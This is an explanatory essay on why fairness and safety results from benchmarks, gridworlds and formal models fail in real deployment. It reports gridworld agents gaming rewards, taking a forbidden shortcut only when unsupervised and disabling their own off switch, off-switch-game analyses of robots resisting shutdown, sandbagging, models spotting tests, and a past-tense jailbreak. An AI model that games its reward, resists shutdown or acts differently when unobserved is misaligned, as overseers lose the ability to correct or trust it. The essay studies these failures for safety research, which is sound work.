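# Why AI Fairness and Safety Results from Controlled Settings Can Fail in Real Use

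## What a passed test or a proof does and does not say

Developers and researchers test artificial intelligence (AI) systems for fairness and safety, mostly before anyone relies on them. Fairness tests check whether a system treats groups of people differently, for instance by rejecting more loan applications from one ethnic group than another. Safety tests check for harmful behaviour or dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. Most tests take place in a controlled setting, where the tester fixes most of the conditions: a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule), a simulation, a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) or a mathematical model. Deployment means using a system on real people or tasks, with real consequences. Systems that pass in a controlled setting sometimes fail in deployment, and researchers disagree about why.

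Every fairness or safety result of this kind has the form "if these assumptions hold, the system has property P". A proof establishes P for every case that meets its assumptions. A test gives weaker support, since the tester observes P in a sample of cases and infers that it holds in similar ones. If an assumption fails, the result is no longer a reason to believe P, though P may still be true. For example, a system may stay fair among people quite unlike those in the test data, but someone has to check again to find out.

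People tend to leave out the conditions when they report results. A developer writes "the model is unbiased" when the evidence supports something closer to "the model flagged men and women at similar rates on last year's applications". *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which takes its examples from automated driving, proposes an "evaluation contract" under which anyone who makes a claim about a deployed system must define the range of conditions in which it applies and name the denominator, meaning the total against which they count failures. Denominators matter just as much in fairness.

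### One hundred applicants

Suppose a city uses a model to pick out benefit applications for investigation. Officials try it on 100 past applications that they have already checked by hand. Forty of these contained an error and 60 did not. The results fit in a table that statisticians call a confusion matrix:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the application | 30 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 40 |
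| No error | 12 (false positives) | 48 (true negatives) | 60 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of the group for whom the predicted condition is true, is 40%. The true positive rate is the share of faulty applications that the model catches: 30 out of 40, or 75%. Four other figures come up often in arguments about fairness:

- The flag rate is the share of all applicants whom the model flags: 42 out of 100, or 42%.
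- The false positive rate is the share flagged among people who should not be: 12 out of 60, or 20%.
- The false positive share sets the wrongly flagged people against everyone in the group: 12 out of 100, or 12%.
- The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who should not have been flagged: 12 out of 42, or 28.6%.

The last three figures all describe the same 12 people. A city spokesman could truthfully put the rate of mistakes at 12%, 20% or nearly 29%. Papers also use different names for the same quantity. The flag rate, for example, is called the "overall positive rate" in *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024). The safest habit is to check the denominator. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) sorts the error rates this way. The false positive rate is a fraction of people with a given true outcome, and the false discovery rate is a fraction of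 people with a given prediction.

Group fairness criteria compare such figures across groups. Demographic parity requires each group to receive the favourable (or unfavourable) decision at the same rate, which here means equal flag rates. Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that criteria based on the confusion matrix can account for underlying differences between the groups, which criteria based only on the rate of positive predictions leave out.

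The two criteria can conflict. In a second group of 100 applicants, only 20 made errors. If the model has the same true positive rate (75%) and false positive rate (20%) for this group as for the first, it flags 15 of the 20 faulty applications and 16 of the 80 sound ones.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
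| Flag rate | 42% | 31% |
| False positive share | 12% | 16% |
| False discovery rate | 28.6% | 51.6% |

Equalised odds holds perfectly. Demographic parity fails by 11 percentage points, and more than half of the flagged people in the second group did nothing wrong. The algebra is short. If *b* is a group's base rate, its flag rate is *b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × FPR, where TPR and FPR stand for the true and false positive rates. When both groups share the same TPR and FPR, the difference between their flag rates is therefore

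(*b*₁ − *b*₂) × (TPR − FPR),

which in this case is 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.11. It is zero only if the base rates match or if the model flags faulty and sound applications equally often, in which case it is useless.

This gives a small theorem. If a model satisfies equalised odds and the groups have equal base rates, the model also satisfies demographic parity. The proof is correct, but a city that relied on it for the two groups above would be wrong about its own flag rates, because those groups have different base rates. Officials could not have learned this from the proof and would have needed to measure the base rates.

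### Language models and three kinds of bias mitigation

The model in the example only turns a file into a score. Much recent work on fairness and safety concerns language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. A prompt is the input that someone gives such a model, for example a question, or a job advertisement and a CV with an instruction to assess the candidate. As the model processes a prompt, each layer of its network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision and uses tools such as a web browser or a file system.

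Bias mitigation is any change to data, prompt, model or decision rule meant to reduce differences in treatment between groups. Reweighting gives some training examples more influence than others; Amsterdam used it on a model for screening welfare applications. An anti-bias prompt tells a language model not to let demographic traits affect its decision, and researchers have tried such prompts in hiring experiments. Internal mitigation edits the model's activations so that a trait such as race no longer affects the output. In each case the developer measures the disparity before and after the change in a particular setting, and the result may not hold under other conditions.

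### What testers usually assume

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) catalogues the assumptions behind fairness claims about predictive models, many of them unstated. Perhaps the most basic is that the people in the data resemble the people the model will be used on. Courts in the United States use models to predict whether a defendant will commit a crime before trial. Nobody can observe that outcome for a defendant who stays in jail, so developers typically build these models from records of people judges released. Courts then apply them to everyone under arrest. Lenders face the same difficulty, because they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

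Testers also assume that the labels, the recorded "true" outcomes, are correct. Pretrial models commonly use re-arrest as a stand-in for crime. Mitchell and colleagues note that if the police arrest members of one group more readily, that group will look more criminal in the data whatever its members did. Wrong labels change the fairness metrics. If six of the 12 false positives in the first group above had made errors that the officials overlooked, the group's false positive rate would be 6 out of 54, or 11%, instead of 20%. If officials overlook errors more often in one group than in another, the table can show a false disparity or hide a real one.

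Another common assumption is that the decision threshold stays fixed. Most predictive models produce a score, and someone chooses the cut-off above which a case is flagged. A developer might show that error rates are equal across groups at a cut-off of 60 out of 100. If the agency later raises the cut-off to 75 because it has too few investigators, the numbers of true and false positives and negatives all change. They may change differently for each group, so the error rates may no longer be equal.

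Language models are also often tested on short items, each presented alone, such as a few lines about a candidate followed by a question. An employer's prompt may contain a full CV, a description of the company, a list of requirements and instructions about tone. An anti-bias prompt that works in the test may not work with this longer input.

Testers also generally assume that people will not react to the system. Standard evaluations treat decisions as a single batch, but Mitchell and colleagues cite work by the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt on how decisions based on predictions can backfire when people change their behaviour in response to their chances of facing a given decision. This approach also treats each decision as separate, although a bank that refuses a loan to one member of a family may make it harder for another to repay theirs. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026)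 adds that people find new uses for a system after its release. Its example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2016 and withdrew within a day after users had steered it into offensive posts.

The last assumption is that the model behaves in the test as it would anywhere else. This is true of a formula that scores loan applications, since the same input always yields the same score. It is much less obvious for a language model, because a prompt can contain signs that it comes from a test.

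### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which surveys evidence published before December 2025 and concentrates on the risks of the most capable systems. It does not cover bias, which the previous edition did, so its findings apply to fairness mostly by analogy.

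Some of the reasons it gives are flaws in the tests. Many benchmarks are out of date or cover too narrow a set of tasks. Others suffer from data contamination, which means that the test questions were in the model's training data and it may have memorised the answers. Most developers neither track nor disclose this. Models can also use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions correctly without the skill that the test is supposed to measure. All of these flaws inflate scores. Bengio and colleagues also describe "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability during an evaluation, and which researchers have so far observed in experiments. Too low a score on a test of dangerous skills is more serious than an inflated programming score that disappoints a customer, because it could lead a company to release a model it should have held back.

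Test results also may not carry over to real use because workplaces differ from laboratories. In one study that the survey cites, an AI agent wrote code that functioned, but people still had to do substantial work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. In another, a model's accuracy when working alone poorly predicted how well a person and the model performed together. Accuracy on mathematics problems can also fall significantly when someone adds irrelevant information to the question. In a record of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

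In one study, researchers trained language models further to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only in deployment. That seems a little too strong, because the study's researchers found the errors once they thought to look for them. The study is stronger evidence against the standard benchmarks than against testing in general.

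It is hard, however, to look for the right thing when a system has so many possible uses. Researchers have got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense, which a tester who tries only the present tense will miss. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

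Models have improved a great deal since the survey's cut-off date, but the complaint is still current. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), which appeared in August, starts from the same failure of prediction and gives a practical reason for it. Organisations have limited time and money for testing, so they can try only some of the tasks a system will face, and real tasks are usually more complex and varied than test items. Human intuition is a poor guide to the untested tasks, because AI systems often fail at things that people find easy. The paper compares two ways of describing a high jumper. The first is that she cleared 85% of her attempts, and the second is that she clears any bar up to two metres and none above it. Only the second helps to predict what she will do at a height she has never tried, because it states the condition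 under which she succeeds.

### Five positions and three questions

Researchers draw different lessons from the gap between controlled results and real use. Some defend controlled settings and argue that researchers should start with the simple version of a problem, because one that nobody can solve under simple conditions is unlikely to be solved under complicated ones. Others attribute the failures to distribution shift, a difference between the data in the test and the data in use. Critics of current benchmarks think that many tests measure the wrong behaviour and would mislead even if the data never changed. A fourth group holds that fairness and safety are properties of the whole institution, including its staff, rules and appeal procedures, and that nobody can establish either by examining the model alone. The most recent explanation is evaluation awareness, which means that a model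 can tell a test from real use and may behave differently as a result.

These positions disagree on three questions that evidence can address. Do bias fixes still work when a language model reads a prompt like a real employer's instead of a short test item? Do they still work when a public agency first applies a corrected model to people who were not in its data? And can more realistic tests, such as having an unreleased model respond to real past conversations, predict how it will behave after release?

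## The case for solving the problem in a simplified setting first

In a controlled setting, a researcher can change one thing and hold everything else fixed. If a model ranks two CVs differently and the CVs differ only in the name, the name caused the difference. In a real hiring round, candidates differ in hundreds of ways, so it is hard to tell which differences affected the ranking. Other researchers can also repeat a controlled experiment exactly. Nobody gets hurt when the system fails in a controlled setting, so researchers can let it fail thousands of times before anyone relies on it.

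Simplified settings also make counterexamples easier to find. Nobody can check a claim such as "this training method produces safe systems" against every possible case, but a single failure refutes it. A team can find that failure on a board of 36 squares, which takes far less work to build than a robot.

### Eight problems on a small grid

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) sets out this approach for reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the designer attaches to events. A gridworld is a board, here of at most 10 by 10 cells, on which the agent moves one cell at a time. The paper uses such simple worlds because they make learning easy and leave few confounding factors. It also describes these worlds as minimal safety checks, since an algorithm that misbehaves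 on a grid is unlikely to behave well in a much more complicated setting.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents grid environments for eight safety problems. The agent sees its reward, while a hidden "performance function" scores what the designers wanted. In four of the problems, the two scores can differ. In one of these, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal worth 50 points, and each step loses one point. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, so the agent could still put it back. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses five of the grids, the short route earns 45 points of visible reward but only 35 on the hidden score, and the longer one earns 43 on both. An agent that sees only the reward will therefore choose the short route, because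 it earns two more points.

Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each grid. Both learned to collect the visible reward and did badly on the hidden score. In a boat race, they moved back and forth over one reward tile instead of completing laps. In a tomato garden, they stepped into a cell that makes every plant look watered. They took a forbidden shortcut when the grid showed that no supervisor was present, but avoided it otherwise. A2C also learned to detour to a button that disables its own off switch. Rainbow did not learn this detour, which is what theory had predicted for algorithms of its type.

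In the other four problems, the reward is correct and something else causes the difficulty. One grid tests distribution shift by training the agent to cross a lava lake by a bridge, then moving the bridge one cell up or down for the test. Rainbow averaged −72.5 points in the test and A2C averaged −78.5. Some runs went straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out.

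Another grid shows how well a simple setting can isolate a cause. It contains a flask of whisky that is worth five points but makes 90% of the agent's later moves random. Rainbow learned to drink it. Leike and colleagues then replaced the rule Rainbow uses to update its estimates of how good each position is. The original rule calculates a position's value as if the agent will always make the best move from there, while the replacement uses the moves the agent actually makes, including the random ones. The modified agent learned to walk around the flask, so the original update rule had caused the problem. It would be very hard to isolate a cause this clearly with a robot in a factory.

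Passing these grid tests means much less than failing them because, as Leike and colleagues say, a set of tests can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none. Even a failure can mislead, because a simple world may leave out clues that a system would use in a real one. Nothing in the tomato garden indicates that the special cell is a trick rather than a real sprinkler, and Leike and colleagues concede that the task may seem unfair. There is some evidence that the failures carry over to richer worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), from the Partnership on AI, introduced a more complex, though still simulated, environment for studying side effects, and agents there also earned high rewards while doing a lot of unnecessary damage. Researchers still use the grids for newer systems. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) returns to the boat race, the tomato garden and the off switch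 with agents built on language models.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a mathematical model instead of an experiment to study when a machine would let a person switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, even without a built-in instinct for self-preservation, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off.

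In the game, a robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, a human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to produce as much value as possible for the human. She knows how much the action is worth to her, but the robot is unsure.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot defers to a perfectly rational human, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The human's choice gives the robot information it lacks, and that information is worth the extra 4 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the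 robot assigns some probability to both the action being good and the action being bad.

Real people make mistakes. Let *q* be the probability that the human makes the wrong choice, in either direction. She now allows a good action with probability 1 − *q* and a bad one with probability *q*, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *q*) − 0.4 × 10 × *q* = 6 − 10*q*.

This is more than 2 only if *q* is below 0.4. In general, with these payoffs, a robot that gives the good outcome a probability *p* of more than one half does best to defer when *q* < 1 − *p*. This means the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot would be if it went ahead.

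The rule depends on the robot's estimate of *p*. Suppose the true probability is still 0.6 but the robot estimates it at 0.95. It then calculates that acting at once is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10*q*.

| | True value (*p* = 0.6) | Value as the robot calculates it (*p* = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 9 |
| Defer, human never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Defer, human errs 5% of the time | 5.5 | 9 |
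| Defer, human errs 10% of the time | 5 | 8.5 |
| Defer, human errs 40% of the time | 2 | 5.5 |

The overconfident robot defers only if the human errs less than 5% of the time. With a human who errs 10% of the time, it acts at once and gets 2 on average, when it could have gotten 5 by deferring.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized this trade-off, noting that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. In their own model of an error-prone human, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, and the robot again defers only if it is uncertain enough or the human is reliable enough. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the human signals her preferences to the robot. When she is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

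Making the robot as uncertain as possible does not solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies produces less value for its owner, and that the loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. They left the effects of a mistaken model to future work.

### A sign error

A reply came the next year. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when the robot's program contains a bug. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory to which the off-switch game belongs. In it a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences while learning what they are.)

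In Carey's game, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. It loses 50 points in 5% of all games, which lowers the average score by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9 to the average, so the human's expected score is negative however well she plays.

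Adding an off switch does not help. The faulty robot treats the order to shut down as evidence about which of the two values is true, but calculates that carrying on is better in either case. The theorem about deferring is still correct, but it assumes that the robot has the right probabilities for what the human values, and a robot with this bug does not.

Carey then tried some repairs. If the engineers hard-wire the robot to obey the shutdown order, the human can recommend the safe action and switch off any robot that ignores her, which earns 0.9 on average. But this fails if the robot can find a route on which the switch is out of reach. A large reward for shutting down makes even a properly working robot shut down at once. A reward that exactly compensates the robot for what it gives up works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it leaves the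 robot slightly better off. Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on a small, simple module whose code engineers can verify, and not on all of the robot's information about human values being correct. The rest of the system would also need to have no incentive to remove that module.

*Human Control* (2023) later made the assumptions more explicit. It proves that this kind of agent will accept shutdown under four conditions, including that the agent can bring about its own shutdown, that the human never asks for one unnecessarily, and that the agent knows what the human has observed.

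Carey's paper is at least as much an argument for simplified settings as against them. Its counterexample is a toy game with a handful of states, and anyone can check the arithmetic. It exposed a serious weakness in a design before anyone had built it.

### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes taking the same approach much further. It argues that developers of highly capable systems should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee, as the builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

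They argue that tests alone cannot give this kind of assurance. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. Even a self-driving car that covers a million miles without an intervention has been shown to be safe only in the conditions it drove in. If other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, that record may no longer apply.

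A proof covers only the model of the world, and the world may be too complicated to model well enough. The small theorem about equalised odds had the same weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this objection and give three answers.

A world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a proof covers *n* steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system should then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is a sensible way to state a guarantee, but the guaranteed probability falls quickly as the number of steps grows. Over 1,000 steps, it is about 90% if ε is one in 10,000 and about 37% if ε is one in 1,000. The proof also doesn't supply ε, so someone has to estimate it, and that estimate may be wrong if the world changes.

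They also argue that an AI system could seriously endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. This does not establish that people could oversee such a system, because they may be unable to inspect the models it uses.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty. They doubt anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to interpret, so they suggest that the world model instead list a set of things a person might do and that the verifier check the system against every one.

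Dalrymple and colleagues' last answer is the most convincing. Every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and building a world model at least means writing them down, so that regulators and critics can challenge them. Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor the system in use for signs that the model is inaccurate, and hand control to a simpler backup if they found any. A backup is needed because some systems cannot safely just switch off, such as a self-driving car on a motorway.

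*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn and keep refining a world model that a verifier can analyse. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns, however, that accurate predictions are not enough to make such a system safe. Errors can also enter through its observations, memory, planning or execution of actions, and later updates can make them persist.

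### A guarantee that held on a real robot

The objection has less force when a guarantee needs only a very small model of the world. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) split a robot's software in two. A large controller built on a language model works out where to go and passes a short list of numbers to a tiny neural network. This network also receives 11 distance readings from a laser scanner, and it chooses the next movement. The safety rules refer only to those distances. For instance, the robot must not move forward if the readings straight ahead are below 20 centimetres.

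The small network is simple enough for a verifier to analyse. For the version put on a physical robot, the verifier certified 77.1% of possible inputs as safe, meaning that, with 97.6% confidence, the network breaks a rule in no more than 0.5% of that region. In the remaining 22.9%, a "shield" checks each movement and replaces any that would break a rule.

Corsi and colleagues trained the robot in simulation and then ran it in a real room without retraining. It had no collisions in 18 episodes with the shield on, but collided in 27.8% of episodes with the shield off. It reached its target in 61.1% of episodes either way. A similar robot achieved 71–73% on a related task in simulation, but it also had an overhead picture of the room.

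Safety transferred better than success because the shield didn't need to know the robot's position. The robot needed its position to find the target, and it got this from an external tracking system that tended to drift. The shield used only the robot's laser scanner, and the researchers converted the scanner's readings to the same format and range as in the simulation. The verifier had also checked the small network against every possible message from the controller, so the safety guarantee didn't depend on the controller being right. In one run, the tracker reported the wrong position and the robot lost its way, but it kept avoiding obstacles.

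Eighteen episodes are not many, and a robot that collided in 15% of episodes would still have about a one in 20 chance of completing 18 without a collision. Most of the confidence therefore has to come from the verification, which assumes a working, well-calibrated scanner. When the scanner gets no valid reading in some direction, the software records the maximum distance of three metres, so an obstacle that returns no signal would look like open floor. The rules also cover only what the scanner can measure. Corsi and colleagues point out that the rules could not stop a robot from putting a glass down too near the edge of a table.

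### Automated research on small models

Researchers use benchmarks to study deception and social bias because they can't measure either directly, and a benchmark that gives a quick score lets them try many ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this work to AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, social bias and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), in small open models. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, looked at the score and tried again. Teams of five agents worked for up to 48 hours on each problem.

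The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost every case, they still helped in longer conversations where another AI system tried to provoke the bad behaviour. They beat the best ideas of 28 experienced human researchers, although the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

How far a method carried over depended on the tests used to develop it. The agents normally had to improve three to five different benchmarks at once. When Chen and colleagues gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model reads), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the figures were 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means the model got worse. This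 suggests that developers who must work in a simplified setting should use several different ones.

Along with these improvements, the models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the check meant to reject harmful ones, because it had so few test questions that it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

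Some evidence comes from a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as the researcher, trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet had been optimising for that same audit, so the score may overstate how well its method works. Chen and colleagues describe their tests as only proxies for behaviour in deployment, and they did not check whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks. The social bias tests measured how a model writes about people, for example in reference letters, so an employer who wanted to use the model to choose between candidates would have to test that separately.

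## The view that failures come from changes in the data

Statisticians can often explain a failure in use without faulting the test. On their account, the system had the property that the tester reported, and then the data changed. Someone who knows how the data changed can work out which results still hold, how much worse the others could get, and sometimes how to correct the model. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for detecting sepsis that was in use in the early months of the coronavirus pandemic. Patients and their symptoms changed so much that the model raised 43% more alerts, and staff temporarily switched it off.

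### Four kinds of shift

Researchers sort distribution shifts by what changes and what stays the same. Suppose again that a city uses a model to choose which benefit applications to investigate.

- In a demographic shift, the mix of groups changes. More pensioners apply than before, but their applications resemble those of the pensioners in the test data.
- In a covariate shift, the inputs change (a covariate is an input variable) but their relation to the outcome does not. More applicants have irregular incomes, for instance, while an applicant with an irregular income is as likely as before to have made an error.
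- In a label shift, the base rate changes. Fewer applicants make errors, but faulty applications still look like earlier faulty ones, and sound applications like earlier sound ones.
- A compound shift combines two or more of these.

A fairness measure survives a shift if it depends only on things that the shift leaves alone.

### How an unchanged model can become unfair

Suppose the city's model has a false positive rate of 20% for group A and 25% for group B. In the test data, 50% of group A and 60% of group B had made errors. In use, 7% of each group have made errors.

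| | A, in the test | B, in the test | A, in use | B, in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 60% | 7% | 7% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| False positive share | 10% | 10% | 18.6% | 23.25% |
| Flag rate | 46% | 46% | 23.64% | 27.45% |
| False discovery rate | 21.7% | 21.7% | 78.7% | 84.7% |

The false positive share is the false positive rate multiplied by the share of applications that are sound. In the test, group B had the higher false positive rate but fewer sound applications (40 in every 100, against 50 in group A). These two differences cancelled out, so the model wrongly flagged 10% of each group. In use, 93 of every 100 applications are sound in both groups, so the model wrongly flags a larger share of group B. Flag rates and false discovery rates were also equal in the test and unequal in use.

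The gap in false positive rates was 5 percentage points both in the test and in use, so a tester who checked it would have seen a problem before release. If the tester had looked at any of the last three rows instead, they would have called the model fair.

A drop this large, from 50% or 60% to 7%, could happen if the test data came from past investigations, which officials had opened because something looked wrong. The base rate was also different when Amsterdam used its welfare model.

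### When fairness carries over

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) sets out the general conditions. *V* stands for the model's inputs, *A* for a person's group, *Y* for the true outcome and *S* for the setting, either the test or real use. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and | means "among people with the same".

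- The demographic parity gap stays the same if *V* ⊥ *S* | *A*. Within each group, the inputs must have the same distribution in both settings.
- The equalised odds gap stays the same if *V* ⊥ *S* | *A*, *Y*. The inputs must have the same distribution among people who share both a group and a true outcome.

In the city's case, the condition for demographic parity fails because group A now contains far more sound applications, so its files as a whole look different. The condition for equalised odds holds because group A's sound applications look like its earlier sound ones, and the model flags the same fraction of them. The same is true of group B, so the gap stayed at 5 points. These conditions only keep a gap the same size, so a model that was unfair before the change remains unfair after it.

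| What changes | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of groups | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only the base rates (label shift) | Can change | Unchanged |
| Only the inputs (covariate shift) | Can change | Can change |
| Several things (compound shift) | Depends on the combination | Depends on the combination |

Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* that when label shift differs between groups, a useful model that satisfied demographic parity (equal flag rates) before the shift will still satisfy it afterwards only if the changes in the two base rates happen to offset each other exactly. A group's flag rate moves by the change in its base rate multiplied by TPR − FPR. For group A that is 43 × 0.52 = 22.4 points, and for group B it is 53 × 0.35 = 18.6 points, which leaves a gap of 3.8 points. No base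 rate in group B could have closed this gap, because even if nobody in the group had made an error, the model would still have flagged 25% of them, more than the 23.64% it flags in group A.

The same algebra can help to repair the damage. If the true and false positive rates are the same as in the test, officials can recover each group's base rate without checking a single new application:

base rate = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

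For group A this gives (0.2364 − 0.20) / 0.52 = 0.07, which is correct. Asiaee and Aryan use more refined versions of this idea to estimate the new base rates, adjust the model's scores and choose a new threshold for each group. On simulated data, their method cut the demographic parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020 and lowered accuracy by about two points. But it raised the equalised odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15, so an agency still has to decide which kind of fairness it wants. A simpler method that only reset the thresholds reduced the demographic parity gap almost as much, to 0.023. Both methods require each person's group, which some agencies do not record.

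### Finding out what changed

Developers need to know what kind of shift they face in order to choose a remedy. Schrouff and colleagues designed a test for this and tried it on two medical models.

The method starts with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the graph for skin disease, age and sex influence which condition a patient has, and all three influence what the photographs show. The graph also has a node for the setting, which is either the source (where the developers trained and first tested the model) or the target (where someone wants to use it). An arrow from this node to a variable means that the variable differs between the settings even when its other causes are the same.

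Suppose a skin condition is more common in the target data. Its rate may really have changed, or the patients may simply be older. To tell these apart, the researchers train a small model to predict the setting from age and sex alone. They use its predictions to reweight the patients so that ages and sexes match in the two settings, then compare the condition's frequency again. Any remaining difference means there is an arrow from the setting to the condition. When they compared random splits of one dataset, the test gave a false positive about 5% of the time, as intended. It also identified the right variables when they deliberately changed the number of younger patients with one condition.

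The dermatology model predicts a patient's skin condition from photographs and basic information. Its developers trained it on 12,024 cases from 17 sites in two US states. On other cases from the same service, its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest gap was 12.86 points.

The test found all three basic kinds of shift. The Colombian patients were older than the US patients, with a median age of 44 rather than 40. Three conditions still differed in frequency after reweighting for age and sex. The images also differed between the two datasets for patients with the same condition, age and sex. For example, among women aged 65 and over with one diagnosis, the median case had three photographs in the US data and five in the Colombian data. Neither requirement for fairness to carry over was met.

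The other model predicts, from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care, whether the stay will last more than three days. The researchers took 17,641 patients from the general units of a hospital in Boston, trained the model on 80% of them and kept the rest for tuning and testing. They then applied the model to 10,442 patients from the same hospital's cardiac units. Its accuracy differed between age groups by about 7 points in both places, but patients aged 45 to 64 got worse predictions than others in the general units and better ones in the cardiac units. Here too, the two sets of patients differed in several ways at once (age, sex, medical history and treatment), probably because patients enter the two kinds of unit for different reasons. The model's data did not include those reasons.

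Schrouff and colleagues then applied a standard bias mitigation, adjusting the model's predictions to satisfy equalised odds across age groups in the general units. In those units, the equalised odds gap fell to 0.00001 and the accuracy gap to 0.8 points. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment raised the equalised odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap to 11.4 points. A plausible reason is that the adjustment helped the age groups for which the model had performed badly in the general units, and the model already performed well for some of those groups in the cardiac units.

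This is strong evidence that a bias fix can do harm outside the conditions where it was tested, even within one hospital, but weaker evidence that finding the cause of a failure leads to a way to fix it. The researchers considered an existing method that keeps only the inputs for which fairness is sure to carry over, but in the intensive-care case it would have left the model with no inputs. They recommend that developers collect data early from the places where they expect to use a model, and run the model alongside normal care before it influences any decisions.

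### A limit on how unfair a model can become

A developer may be able to put an upper bound on disparity in use without knowing exactly how the data will change. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) derives such a bound from two quantities for each group. *B* is the most that the group's data can change, and *L* is the most that the disparity can grow per unit of that change.

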